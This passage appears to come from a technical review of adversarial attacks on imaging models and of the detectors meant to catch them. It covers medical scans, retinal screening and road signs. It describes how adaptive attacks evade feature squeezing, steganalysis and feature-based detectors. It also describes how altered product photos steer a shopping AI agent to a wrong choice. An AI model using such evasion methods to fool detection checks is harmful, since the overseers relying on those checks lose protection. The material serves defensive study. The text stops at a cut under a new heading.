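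As *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* (2021) explains, such incomplete measurements generally don't determine a single image, even when they contain no noise at all. If x is the true image and A the measuring process, the scanner records y = Ax. Some patterns z leave no trace in the measurements that the scanner takes, so that Az = 0, and therefore

A(x + z) = Ax + Az = y

The image with the false detail z fits the measurements exactly as well as the true image, so a program that checked the finished image against the measurements would accept either one.

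The review *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI* (2023) summarises two ways learned reconstruction can fail, which Antun and colleagues showed in *PNAS* in 2020. Small, almost undetectable perturbations of the measurements could cause severe artefacts in the image, and small structural changes, such as a tumour, might not appear in it. A radiologist is much more likely to notice the artefacts and can then order another scan, but a missing tumour leaves nothing to notice, as with the removals in the CT study.

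Darestani and colleagues replied that older methods have the same weakness. The review reports that they tested ℓ1-norm minimisation, which favours simple images that fit the measurements, and found that it was also sensitive to such problems and less robust than the networks. This reply answers the claim that hospitals take on a special risk when they switch to neural networks. It doesn't make the errors easier to see, and reconstructing the same measurements with an older method may not catch them, because that method may fail in the same way.

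The review *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* (2025) advises similar caution with learned and conventional ways of speeding up MRI. It distinguishes hallucinations, realistic details that the software adds or removes, from instability, in which a small change in the input badly degrades the image. The risk of hallucinations grows as the scanner takes fewer measurements. The review states that no method can be perfectly accurate, stable and free of hallucinations at once.

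Some errors in reconstructed scans can occur without an attack. Too much smoothing can imitate a sign of prostate cancer, and subtle findings near the edge of the prostate can disappear. A radiologist who found a discrepancy between two reconstructions would therefore probably report a software fault before suspecting an attack.

Mirsky and colleagues consider a digital signature from the scanner the best way to detect tampering with a finished scan. The standard file format for medical images supports signatures, although they hadn't seen a hospital system use them. A signature would have exposed their own attack. But if the reconstruction software inside the scanner had added a false nodule or removed a real one, the scanner would sign the incorrect image. The hospital could investigate such a case later only if it had kept the raw measurements, which would need their own signature.

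## Feature squeezing and other software detectors

Radiologists seldom have a second version of a scan to compare with the first, but software can make a simplified copy of any picture and check whether a classifier treats both versions alike. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, used this idea to detect attacks on classifiers. They argued that pictures contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers exploit the surplus. Each pixel of a scanned handwritten 7 can have any of 256 shades of grey, but a person can read the digit just as well in black and white. Removing the extra shades should therefore have little effect on how a classifier labels an ordinary picture, but it may undo an attack that depends on them.

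### How the method works

The detector takes four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the picture and record the probability it gives each label.
2. Simplify, or "squeeze", the picture and run the same classifier on the result.
3. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities.
4. Reject the picture if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The distance is

score = Σ |p_k(x) − p_k(s(x))|, summed over all labels k

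where x is the picture, s(x) is its squeezed version and p_k is the probability the classifier gives label k. The score is 0 when the two answers are identical. It reaches its maximum of 2 when the classifier is certain of one label before squeezing and certain of a different one afterwards.

Suppose a classifier knows only three animals, and an attacker has altered a photograph of a cat so that it looks like a dog to the software. The table compares it with an ordinary photograph of a dog. (The numbers are made up.)

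| Label | Attacked cat, as received | Attacked cat, squeezed | Ordinary dog, as received | Ordinary dog, squeezed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5% | 85% | 5% | 8% |
| Dog | 90% | 10% | 90% | 86% |
| Fox | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The attacked photograph scores 0.80 + 0.80 + 0 = 1.6 and the ordinary one scores 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.08, so any threshold between 0.08 and 1.6 separates them.

Xu and colleagues used three squeezers. The first reduces the number of shades, leaving only eight levels at three bits per colour. Values of 130 and 136 (out of 255) then both become 146, so a change of 6 disappears. But a change across a rounding boundary grows. For example, 126 becomes 109 and 129 becomes 146, so a change of 3 becomes 37. The second, a median filter, replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated specks. The third is non-local means, which is itself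 an old denoiser.

Different squeezers undo different attacks. Reducing the number of shades does little against an attack that changes a few pixels a lot, but the median filter usually removes those pixels. An operator doesn't know which attack to expect, so the detector runs several squeezers and uses the highest score. This also raises the scores of ordinary pictures, because each one is scored by the squeezer that damages it most.

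Setting the threshold requires only ordinary pictures. Xu and colleagues chose it so that no more than 5% of their ordinary training pictures scored above it. A detector trained on examples of attacks can miss a kind of attack that was not among them, as Reid and colleagues' detector did when they left one super-resolution model out of its training.

### The results from 2017

Xu and colleagues tested the detector on eleven attacks, with 100 pictures for each. The attackers did not know about the detector. The detection rates below count only attacks that fooled the classifier.

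| Pictures | Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs) | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% |

The thresholds show that attacks are much harder to detect on photographs than on digits. On MNIST, the detector raises an alarm if squeezing moves more than about 0.15 percentage points of probability from one label to another. On ImageNet, squeezing changes the predictions for ordinary photographs so much that the threshold has to be over 400 times as high. Squeezing could change a prediction from 80% "dog" and 20% "cat" to 20% "dog" and 80% "cat", a score of 1.2, without triggering an alarm.

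Detection rates also varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On ImageNet, the detector caught 92 to 100% of the pictures from six versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, but only 43% of those from FGSM, one of the oldest and simplest attacks. On CIFAR-10, it caught 21% of the FGSM pictures. Xu and colleagues suspect that the simpler attacks survive squeezing because they make larger changes. Six of the nine attacks in the ImageNet test were Carlini-Wagner versions, so a test with a different mix could have given a much lower average.

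With a stricter threshold, a detector misses many more attacks. To compare their method with a rival, Xu and colleagues lowered the false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 from 4.93% to 1.28%, and the detection rate fell from 84.53% to 61.88%. On MNIST, the detection rate was 78.75% at a false alarm rate of 0.40%. Even a false alarm rate of 1.28% would be far too high for an office scanner, because attacks on it are rare.

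### Comparing answers before and after a denoiser

A chain with a denoiser already produces a raw and a denoised version of every picture, so the operator can compare them by also running the downstream model on the raw one. In feature squeezing, the model mislabels the raw adversarial picture, and processing restores the right label. An attack on a denoiser may reverse this, so that the model labels the raw picture correctly and the denoised one wrongly. The comparison works in both cases because it measures only the difference between the model's two outputs.

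Xu and colleagues describe a simple case of this reversed kind. A picture can look plain grey to a person when every pixel is slightly above or below the middle value. A filter that reduces the picture to pure black and white can then reveal any image the attacker chose. They note that their detector would easily catch this, because the classifier would give different answers before and after the filter.

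Nobody seems to have tested a comparison of the classifier's labels before and after denoising against MIGA, but the accuracies that Li and colleagues published give a lower bound on the share of wrong outputs it would flag. With the denoiser Restormer, the classifier labelled 70.62% of the perturbed pictures correctly before denoising and 51.54% afterwards. At least 19.08% of the pictures must therefore have gone from a right label to a wrong one, and the comparison would flag all of these. The classifier got 48.46% of the denoised pictures wrong, so the comparison would flag at least 39% of the wrong outputs.

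In general, if the classifier is right on a share b of the attacked pictures before denoising and a share a afterwards, then

attacked pictures with different labels ≥ b − a

wrong outputs flagged ≥ (b − a) / (1 − a)

The classifier's labels before and after denoising can also differ on unattacked pictures. The classifier was right on 83.00% of the unattacked noisy pictures before Restormer denoised them and 89.85% afterwards, so the labels must differ on at least 6.85% of these pictures. They can differ on at most 27.15%, the sum of the two error rates (17.00% and 10.15%), which would happen if the classifier got no picture wrong both times. The table gives the same calculation for all four denoisers.

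| Denoiser | Attacked pictures with different labels | Wrong outputs flagged | Ordinary pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restormer | At least 19.08% | At least 39% | 6.85–27.15% |
| Xformer | At least 39.46% | At least 61% | 1.73–32.27% |
| PromptIR | At least 53.15% | At least 68% | 2.77–31.23% |
| AFM | At least 31.93% | At least 56% | 3.43–30.57% |

This estimate is calculated from published accuracies, not from testing a detector, and it assumes the attacker doesn't know about the comparison. The true detection rates could be anywhere between the lower limits and 100%. Attacked pictures clearly cause more disagreements than ordinary ones with PromptIR, and by smaller margins with Xformer and AFM. With Restormer, it is unclear whether they cause more, because the lower limit for attacked pictures is below the upper limit for ordinary ones.

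False alarms are a serious problem even at their lowest. With Restormer, a million ordinary pictures would produce at least 68,500. Many would occur because the denoiser had corrected a wrong label, as it is meant to. An operator could reduce them by comparing probabilities, as in feature squeezing, and ignoring cases where the classifier was unsure about the raw input. But without the classifier's probabilities, nobody can work out how many attacks would still trigger an alarm.

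Heavier noise would also weaken the guarantee, so the comparison is least dependable on the images that most need denoising. If the noise lowered the classifier's accuracy on PromptIR's perturbed inputs from 74.46% to 40%, and the accuracy after denoising stayed the same, the guaranteed share of flagged outputs would fall from 68% to 24%.

An operator who gets an alarm also has to decide which label to believe. Always using the label from the raw input would avoid this decision. With Restormer, this would lower accuracy by 6.85 percentage points on ordinary pictures and raise it by 19.08 points on attacked ones, so it would improve overall accuracy only if more than about a quarter of all pictures were attacked. With PromptIR, the threshold is roughly 5%. But attackers would soon notice that the denoiser no longer affected the label and attack the classifier directly.

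To detect changed words, the operator could run text-recognition software on the raw and denoised pictures and compare the results. The calculation above can't be repeated for text because Li and colleagues don't report reading scores for the raw inputs.

### Traces in a single picture

Some detectors look for traces of the attack itself and need only one version of the picture. Steganography hides a message in a picture by changing its pixels slightly, and steganalysis detects such changes. An adversarial perturbation also changes many pixels slightly, so the same tools can find it.

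Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, trained the steganalysis network SRNet on 15,651 pairs of original and attacked photographs. With the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, SRNet detected between 93.3% and 94.8% of the pictures from each of four attacks, although its training examples came only from the crudest of them, FGSM. For the attack that was hardest to detect, the average change was about equivalent to changing one colour value in 21 by one level out of 255.

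Bonnet and colleagues then tried to evade detection. Methods for hiding messages estimate where a change would stand out statistically, and they used these estimates to reshape the perturbations. At the setting that hid the perturbations best, SRNet's detection rate fell from 93.3% to 20.7%. A simpler detector caught only 3.8% of attacked pictures, flagging them less often than ordinary ones. The chance of fooling both the classifier and SRNet rose from 5.9% to 69.9%.

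The attacker didn't need SRNet to achieve this, because the estimates came from general models of which changes look natural. The perturbations became nearly three times as large, but Bonnet and colleagues still judged them imperceptible, based on the two most distorted examples that had fooled SRNet. They didn't test SRNet after retraining it on the reshaped pictures, which they left for later work.

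People can also look for traces of an attack if software makes them visible. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that magnifies whatever in a picture departs from the smoothness expected of a natural image, without needing the original for comparison. In the paper's example photograph, five common attacks leave patterns that are plainly visible after magnification. People can tell from the pattern which attack produced it in some cases.

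Zhang and colleagues' own attack leaves no visible pattern in the same photograph. It keeps the perturbation smooth where the photograph is smooth, such as in the sky, and allows abrupt changes only at edges and in rough textures. They report that adding this smoothing reduced the distortion without changing the attack's success rate. The smoothing therefore hid the attack from inspection under magnification without requiring larger changes to the image, whereas evading SRNet did require them.

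### Do the traces survive denoising?

Bonnet and colleagues examined pictures that had not been denoised, so their detection rates don't carry over to denoised output. A denoiser removes faint, irregular detail, which is where many traces of an attack lie. It also leaves its own marks on every picture. A detector trained on camera photographs might flag those marks as an attack, so it would need retraining on ordinary output from the denoiser in use.

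If an operator searched the raw input instead, before the denoiser has removed anything, the magnified image would mostly show noise. Magnification relies on natural pictures being locally smooth, and a noisy picture isn't.

A trained detector has a better chance. MIGA's perturbations change a typical pixel in the text pictures by roughly 10 levels out of 255, while the noise in those pictures has a typical size of about 16, judging by their PSNR. These changes are far larger than the ones SRNet found in clean photographs. A network trained on noisy pictures with and without MIGA's perturbations might learn to separate them, although nobody seems to have tried. Its false alarm rate could rise on pictures from a camera with a different kind of noise.

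After denoising, a detector has to look for something other than the faint pattern that caused the false word, because that pattern may be gone and the word now appears in clean letters. The spectral detector by Reid and colleagues found traces in finished pictures, but only in those from tampered models. There seems to be no detection rate for MIGA's output at a fixed false alarm rate.

### Cleaning as a test

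Purifiers are generative models that try to remove an attack from a picture before another model processes it. If attacked pictures need more cleaning than ordinary ones, or are harder to rebuild, purifiers might also help detect attacks.

Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, found such a difference with a masked autoencoder, a network that fills in hidden patches of a picture from the visible ones. The network filled in patches much worse when the pictures contained invisible perturbations. It relied mostly on visible patches that resembled the hidden one when the picture was clean, but gave more weight to distant patches that looked different when the picture had been attacked.

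Dou and colleagues use this effect to clean pictures, not to flag them. It would be easy to turn into a detector, because the operator has the hidden patches and can compare them with the network's version without a clean original. Choosing a threshold would be harder. Dou and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error for attacked pictures, but that limit is only half the error for clean ones minus a further term, so it does not rule out some attacked pictures having smaller errors than clean ones.

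Noise would make the threshold harder to set. No network can predict random noise in a hidden patch from the patches around it, so every noisy raw input would have a large error, attacked or not. The denoised output is easier to predict, but if the attack has changed a word and the new letters match the rest of the sign, the network may predict them accurately too.

In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) give a reason to be cautious about estimating an attack's strength from the picture. They tested an AI agent that reads a web page with five products and picks the one a user asked for. The attacker altered the photograph of a wrong product so that the agent would choose it. People could see the changes, but two people who labelled the altered photographs recognised the products at least as accurately as in clean ones.

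One of the purifiers, SSNI, estimates how much noise to add to each picture before removing that noise. The estimate barely changed for altered photographs, so it would be a poor way to detect them. The table gives the average estimates, on a scale where 1 is the most noise the purifier can add.

| | Estimated noise level |
|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 0.07848 |
| Increase for altered photographs | 0.00082 (95% interval 0.00002 to 0.00177) |

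The increase is about 1%. These altered photographs contained broad, gradual patterns, which the estimator apparently treated as ordinary picture content. An automatic estimate may therefore miss changes that people can see. Dou and colleagues studied much fainter perturbations and used a different measure, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The poor estimates also made SSNI a weaker defence than a fixed noise level at which the agent was equally accurate on clean pages. The agent chose correctly on 56.7% of the attacked pages with SSNI and on 75.0% with the fixed level.

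Comparing the agent's choices with and without a purifier looks more promising than relying on the estimate. One group of attacks made the undefended agent pick the attacker's product on 37 of 60 pages. With DC-4, a purifier that uses fixed noise levels, the agent chose correctly on 85.0% of the pages, so it was wrong on about nine. Its choice must therefore have changed on at least 28 of the 37 pages, or 76%. On clean pages, its accuracy was 93.0% without the purifier and 90.0% with it, so the choices would differ in 3 to 17% of cases. These detection and false alarm rates are again calculated from published accuracies, not measured by testing a detector.

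The squeezers from 2017 would probably do much worse on these pages. Lin and colleagues built their attacks to survive the compression and resizing that websites apply to pictures. When they reduced the colours to three bits, much as feature squeezing does, the agent chose correctly on 40.0% of the pages, compared with at most 38% without any defence. In most cases the agent probably made the same wrong choice on the squeezed and unsqueezed pages, so comparing the two would not have detected the attack.

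In these experiments, the attacker targeted the agent and knew nothing about the purifier. When an attacker targets a denoiser, the cleaning step causes the error, so the operator would need a second purifier for the comparison. For an attack that changes words, that purifier would help only if it didn't preserve the false ones. DiffPure mostly preserved them in MIGA's text experiment.

### Attackers who know the detector

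The high detection rates above come from tests against attackers who did not try to avoid detection. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used adaptive attacks against ten published detectors and bypassed all of them. Bonnet and colleagues cite that paper when they complain that researchers often overclaim the security of their defences.

Warren He and colleagues defeated an early version of feature squeezing the same year, with a reported success rate of 100%. Xu and colleagues repeated this attack on their final detector for handwritten digits. It succeeded on 68% of the digits when any wrong label would do, and on 44% or 24% when the attacker needed a particular one.

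Xu and colleagues object that these attacks could change pixels without limit and often produced digits that were unrecognisable or obviously odd. When they capped the change to each pixel at 30% of the full range, the success rate fell to 1% when any wrong label counted as success and 0% when the attack had to produce a particular one. Their objection is fair if somebody looks at the images, but an automated system may have nobody checking them.

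The result also covers only digits, where the detector has its strictest threshold. On photographs, an attacker has much more freedom, because the two answers can differ by up to 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 2 without raising an alarm. Xu and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack on photographs because they lacked a suitable version of one of the squeezers. An earlier study by He and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 with a simpler set of squeezers and reported results similar to those on digits.

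A defender can make the squeezing unpredictable by randomly varying the cut-off between black and white. When Xu and colleagues did this, the success rates of attacks with no limit on their changes fell from 68%, 44% and 24% to about 17%, 16% and 8%. When the attacker prepared for three different cut-offs at once, the rates rose to about 47%, 35% and 29%, the last of which is higher than it was without randomness. The altered digits also looked stranger.

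*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), a companion paper, states that the success of simple squeezing against complicated attacks "does not mean that effective adversarial methods do not exist."

Purifiers resist adaptive attacks better than simple filters do, but these attacks still make them less effective. When Lin and colleagues let the attacker optimise against the defence, the agent's accuracy dropped from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG compression, from 87.5% to 57.5% with DC-4, and from 89.2% to 80.8% with a stronger setting of the same purifier. The researchers treat the purifier figures as upper limits because a better attack could lower them further.

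To evade a before-and-after comparison, an attack on a denoiser would have to produce the same wrong answer from the raw input and the denoised output. MIGA wasn't designed for this, although its perturbations already mislead the classifier on some raw inputs. Nobody seems to have measured how much larger they would have to be to produce matching labels. For text, the false word would also have to be readable in the raw input, which would make the change easier for a person to see, as happened when Li and colleagues removed MIGA's penalty on changes to the input.

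### Why strong claims about detection deserve suspicion

Florian Tramèr's 2022 paper, *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that anyone with a robust detector could in principle build a robust classifier. The two problems are therefore closer in difficulty than they seem, even though a detector only has to refuse a suspicious picture and doesn't have to work out what it shows.

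Suppose a classifier with a detector handles ordinary pictures correctly and without false alarms. Suppose also that if an attacker changes such a picture by any amount up to ε, the system either still gives the right label or raises an alarm. From this one can build a classifier that never refuses a picture and withstands changes of up to ε/2:

1. Take the picture z that arrives, which may have been altered by up to ε/2.
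2. Search all pictures within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts.
3. Give the label that the original classifier assigns to that picture.

The search always finds an accepted picture, because the detector accepts the unaltered original, which lies within ε/2 of z. Any picture the search finds is also within ε/2 of z, so it is within ε of the original, where every accepted picture has the right label. If the detector is robust to changes of up to 8 grey levels per pixel, for example, the new classifier is robust to changes of up to 4.

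Researchers have tried for years to build robust classifiers and found it hard. A paper that reports a nearly perfect detector therefore implies that a far more robust classifier is possible than anyone has built. This could be true, but more likely the attacks used to test the detector were too weak.

The classifier in the proof is unusable in practice because, for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels and changes of up to 4 levels, the number of pictures it must search has more than 140,000 digits. Apart from this search and the factor of two in the size of the change, the proof shows that robust detection would be about as great an achievement as robust classification. It doesn't show that robust detection is impossible.

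The argument also concerns attackers who can use any change up to a fixed size. A detector may still catch attackers who use a standard attack and don't know the detector is there, and many real attackers may be like that. The argument can be applied to a denoiser by treating the denoiser and the downstream model together as the classifier, and the ordinary noisy picture as the original. It then covers only noisy pictures that the detector accepts. A before-and-after comparison gives no guarantee for the ordinary pictures it rejects, which with Restormer are at least 6.85% of them.

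The proof also assumes that the detector decides from the picture alone, so it doesn't apply to cross-checks against another source.

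## Image quality checks in diabetic eye screening

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if it isn't treated in time. Clinics therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, and some use software to determine who needs to see a specialist. The software rejects many photographs because of poor image quality, not signs of an attack, but it is still a rare example of a rejection step in daily medical use.

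### From the camera to the referral

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first system it allowed to screen for the disease without a doctor reading the photographs. The maker, Digital Diagnostics, now sells it as LumineticsCore. The FDA's summary of the decision, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, describes these steps:

1. An operator takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) and one on the macula (the area of sharpest vision). The operator needs training but no earlier experience of photographing eyes.
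2. A program on the clinic's computer sends the four photographs to a server over the internet.
3. Software on the server assesses their quality and looks for signs of disease.
4. The clinic receives one of three results: more than mild retinopathy, no more than mild retinopathy, or insufficient quality.
5. If the quality is insufficient, the operator gets feedback and takes new photographs, sometimes after widening the patient's pupils with drops. A patient who still has no result should see an eye specialist.

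Patients with a positive result also go to a specialist. Those with a negative result come back for another test in 12 months, according to a later FDA clearance listed by Innolitics. An attack that hid the disease could therefore go unnoticed for a year.

AEYE-DS, which the FDA cleared in November 2022, works similarly. According to its Innolitics entry, the program guides the operator in taking one or two photographs per eye and sends them to a server. The server checks their quality and looks for disease, and can return "insufficient quality" instead of a diagnosis.

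### What the check measures

The FDA's summary for IDx-DR specifies colour photographs that are in focus, show the right parts of the retina and measure at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, which covers a later version, adds a 45-degree field of view. The FDA's summary doesn't explain how IDx-DR scores quality.

*A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum* describes another screening system, DeepDR, which uses a neural network to check photographs for artefacts, lack of clarity and poor framing. On 200,136 photographs, the network achieved AUCs of 0.938, 0.920 and 0.968 for these three faults, so it usually ranked a faulty photograph as worse than a good one.

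None of these measurements shows whether a photograph depicts the eye accurately. If someone has erased a haemorrhage from it, the photograph can still be sharp, evenly lit and correctly framed.

The makers also tell clinics what not to submit. Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* excludes poor photographs and those from any camera except one Topcon model. The FDA's summary also excludes scanned pictures and those of anything other than a retina. These instructions to the operator don't show that the software would recognise such pictures.

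Automated quality checks do not always match doctors' judgments of which photographs are usable, even on ordinary photographs. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) examined RetCAD, which scores quality from 0 to 100 and marks photographs below 25 as unusable. Photographs that an ophthalmologist had called uninterpretable scored 32 on average, above the cut-off. IDx-DR seems stricter. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, it gave no result for 81 patients whose photographs were graded by at least one of three ophthalmologists. But none of those patients had a grade from all three, so the photographs were probably borderline.

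A quality check will reject some attacked photographs just because they happen to be blurred or dark. If it rejects a quarter of attacked photographs and a quarter of ordinary ones, a rejection is no evidence of an attack. A rejection could even make an attack less likely if attacked photographs look better than ordinary ones, as MIGA's outputs did by several quality scores. Suppose the check rejected only 5% of attacked photographs but 25% of ordinary ones. When attacks are rare, an accepted photograph would then be about six times as likely as a rejected one to have been attacked.

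### How many photographs fail

In the trial that led to IDx-DR's authorisation, about 4% of patients ended up with a result of insufficient quality. (The FDA's summary gives 38 of 857 patients in one place, but its other figures imply 33 of 852.) This low rate depended on repeated attempts. Only 64.7% of patients had usable photographs on the first attempt, and 23.6% needed three or more retries. Operators had to widen the pupils of 23.6% of patients to get a result.

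Later studies in ordinary clinics found much higher rates:

| Setting | Software | Rejected for quality |
|---|---|---|
| US authorisation trial | IDx-DR | About 4% of patients, after retries |
| Clinics in Thailand | Google's system | More than 20% of images |
| Clinics in India | Google's system (ARDA) | 20.9% of sampled images |
| Diabetes centre in Germany | IDx-DR | 25.5% of patients |
| The same centre | RetCAD | 7.0% of patients, whom it still graded |

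The Thai figure comes from *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review about a field study in 11 clinics. Nurses there photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The software, trained on high-quality photographs, rejected any image below a set standard. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), the researchers' own paper on the study, describes a tension between that standard and the conditions in clinics with few resources.

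Clinics told patients with rejected photographs to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which was hard for people who couldn't easily take time off or had no car. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no disease in a rejected photograph and thought the appointment unnecessary. Some spent time retaking or editing the photograph.

A clinic might also use a denoiser to make its photographs more likely to be accepted. The FDA's summary for IDx-DR describes no denoising step, but if a clinic added one before sending the photographs, the quality check would assess only the denoised output. If the denoiser removed both the noise and a sign of disease, a photograph that would have been rejected could be accepted and produce a false negative result. Without the denoiser, the patient would have had another photograph or a referral.

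According to Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the Thai researchers later changed their procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected photographs together with the patient's medical records before deciding whether a referral was necessary. This change spared some patients a journey. The review would do little against an attack that produces clean pictures, because the specialists reviewed only photographs that the software had rejected.

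*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on a larger Thai study of 7,651 patients, in which regional retina specialists reviewed every image as a safety measure. Of these patients, 31.5% were referred for eye disease, poor vision or unusable images. The specialists' review could expose an attack that changed only the model's output, but if the attack had erased the disease from the image, they would have no more evidence of it than the radiologists who overlooked removed cancers.

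In India, Google's system has screened more than 600,000 patients. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a sample of 4,537 photographs from 45 sites. The system rejected 20.9% of them as unusable, whereas specialists rejected 13.1%. Among patients over 60, the system rejected 32.5%, possibly because cataracts and similar problems cloud the view and older pupils widen less. Google had deliberately set a strict standard so that the diagnostic model would receive better photographs. The clinics referred every patient with an unusable photograph.

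The German centre never widened patients' pupils, which probably explains much of the gap between its results and the US trial's. IDx-DR rejected the photographs of 438 of 1,716 patients, and another 133 had no photographs or too few. Among patients with a result, it found 90.2% of cases of more than mild retinopathy. That share fell to 52.7% when Poschkamp and colleagues included patients without a result. Many studies leave such patients out. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a review, cites an earlier review in which about 31 studies had excluded unusable images.

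Rejection rates between 4% and 25% therefore reflect the light, the patients' pupils and the standard that the maker chose.

### When the diagnostic model abstains

A photograph that passes the quality check may still get no diagnosis if the model's confidence is too low. *Enhancing Safety in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2025) describes a simple rule that sends a case to a human expert if the probability of the model's top diagnosis is below a threshold, for example 0.7. The researchers varied the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. A higher threshold lowers the risk of a wrong diagnosis but leaves more patients without a diagnosis from the model.

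They also tried two other measures of uncertainty. Predictive entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over several diagnoses. Mutual information, used here in a different sense from MIGA's, is high when several plausible versions of the model give different predictions. It is meant to detect photographs unlike those the model was trained on, so it might be more useful than predictive entropy against an attack.

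*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares measures of model uncertainty across several retinal diseases and models. Abstention helped substantially with glaucoma, but how many patients could still get an answer depended on the model and the measure. The benchmark also tested prediction sets, which are lists of possible diagnoses meant to include the right one in a stated share of cases, say 90%. The models' raw lists fell well short of that share, but conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to set the lists' length, brought them close to it. This correction relies on new photographs resembling the labelled ones, and an attacker can choose photographs that differ from them.

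An attacker can also target the threshold directly. If a model has only two possible answers, an attack changes the result once the wrong answer's probability passes 50%. If the model abstains below 70%, the attacker's software must continue until that probability reaches 70%. This may require a larger change to the photograph, so abstention could stop an attacker who can change the photograph only slightly or doesn't know about the threshold.

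### Attacks on retinal photographs

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) reports that an attack with full access to a retinopathy classifier reduced its accuracy to 0%. When the researchers computed the changes to the images on a different model, accuracy fell to 0.01%. They called the changes imperceptible to people, based on a qualitative look at the images.

Cruder attacks are easier to see. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks in ophthalmology, criticises the FGSM and speckle-noise attacks used in one study as "detectable at first glance." A quality check might well reject the resulting images as too noisy.

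*Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery Grading* (2020) describes an attack designed to look like a fault in the exposure. The researchers expected doctors or clinic staff to discard a badly damaged photograph, so they measured the quality of the attacked images with SSIM and BRISQUE. This comes closest to testing an attack against a quality check, but a good BRISQUE score doesn't show that IDx-DR or AEYE-DS would accept the photograph.

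No published experiment seems to have run attacked retinal photographs through a deployed screening system's quality check, or through an abstention rule, and reported detection and false alarm rates. The claim that these steps would miss an attack that leaves the image looking clean is therefore an inference from what they measure. The inference is strong for a check on focus and framing but weaker for abstention, because an attack may change the model's confidence.

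Dedicated detectors have done well against attackers who don't try to evade them. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) tested detectors that examine the classifier's internal features, the intermediate numbers it computes before giving an answer. They achieved AUCs above 98% on three sets of medical images, including retinal photographs. Attacks on medical images were easier to detect than attacks on everyday photographs.

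The advantage largely disappeared when the attacker took the detectors into account. In *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023), the attack makes the internal features of an altered photograph resemble those of clean ones. Against this attack, six detectors had AUCs from 5.6% to 84.2% on retinal photographs, depending on the detector and the attack's settings. At the lowest AUC, the detector almost always rated attacked photographs as more normal than clean ones.

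A detector would also increase the number of rejections. *Medical Aegis* (2021), which proposes a defence against such attacks, measures detection with the false alarm rate fixed at 10%. At the German centre, where 1,145 patients got a result from IDx-DR, that rate would leave about 115 more people without a usable result.

Taking a second set of photographs might be a cheaper check. In a small study for the IDx-DR authorisation, operators photographed 24 people ten times each. The software gave the same diagnosis all ten times for 23 of them and nine times out of ten for the other. Two results for the same person would therefore disagree less than 1% of the time on average. If an attacker altered only one set of photographs, a clinic could notice that the two results differed, with few false alarms. However, half of these people had clear results of each kind from the earlier trial, and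 a group with more borderline cases would probably produce more disagreement. The comparison also fails if the attacker controls the clinic's computer or has supplied a tampered denoiser, because both sets would then pass through the same attack.

### What regulators ask for

FDA rules for this type of device require a process for managing cybersecurity vulnerabilities. In its summary for IDx-DR, the agency says the maker had adequately addressed confidentiality, integrity, availability, malware and attacks that overload the service. Integrity controls have the same limit as a scanner's digital signature, since they miss changes made before the clinic's program sends the photograph. The summary's table of health risks includes false positives, false negatives and operators who supply unsuitable photographs, but has no separate entry for deliberately altered ones.

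In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices from January 2025, the FDA lists "model evasion", meaning inputs crafted to make a model err, among the risks that makers should consider. In its general cybersecurity guidance, the agency asks makers to analyse likely threats and test their protections. Neither document sets a minimum detection rate, and FDA guidance isn't binding.

Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body must approve the device. The requirement was due to apply to such devices from August 2027, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the date to 2 August 2028. The words "where appropriate" give makers considerable discretion, and the article sets no minimum detection rate. A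 maker that cited its image quality check as the required measure would have no published detection rate to support the claim.

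## Warnings and cross-checks in cars that read road signs

In Li and colleagues' drawing of a road sign, the car shows an "Unrecognized Image Warning" when an attack spoils the picture. Cars approved in the European Union have a similar warning, but it appears when the car can't determine the speed limit, so a clean picture of the wrong sign wouldn't trigger it. Similarly, a sharp but altered photograph of a retina would probably pass a quality check.

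### What sets off a warning

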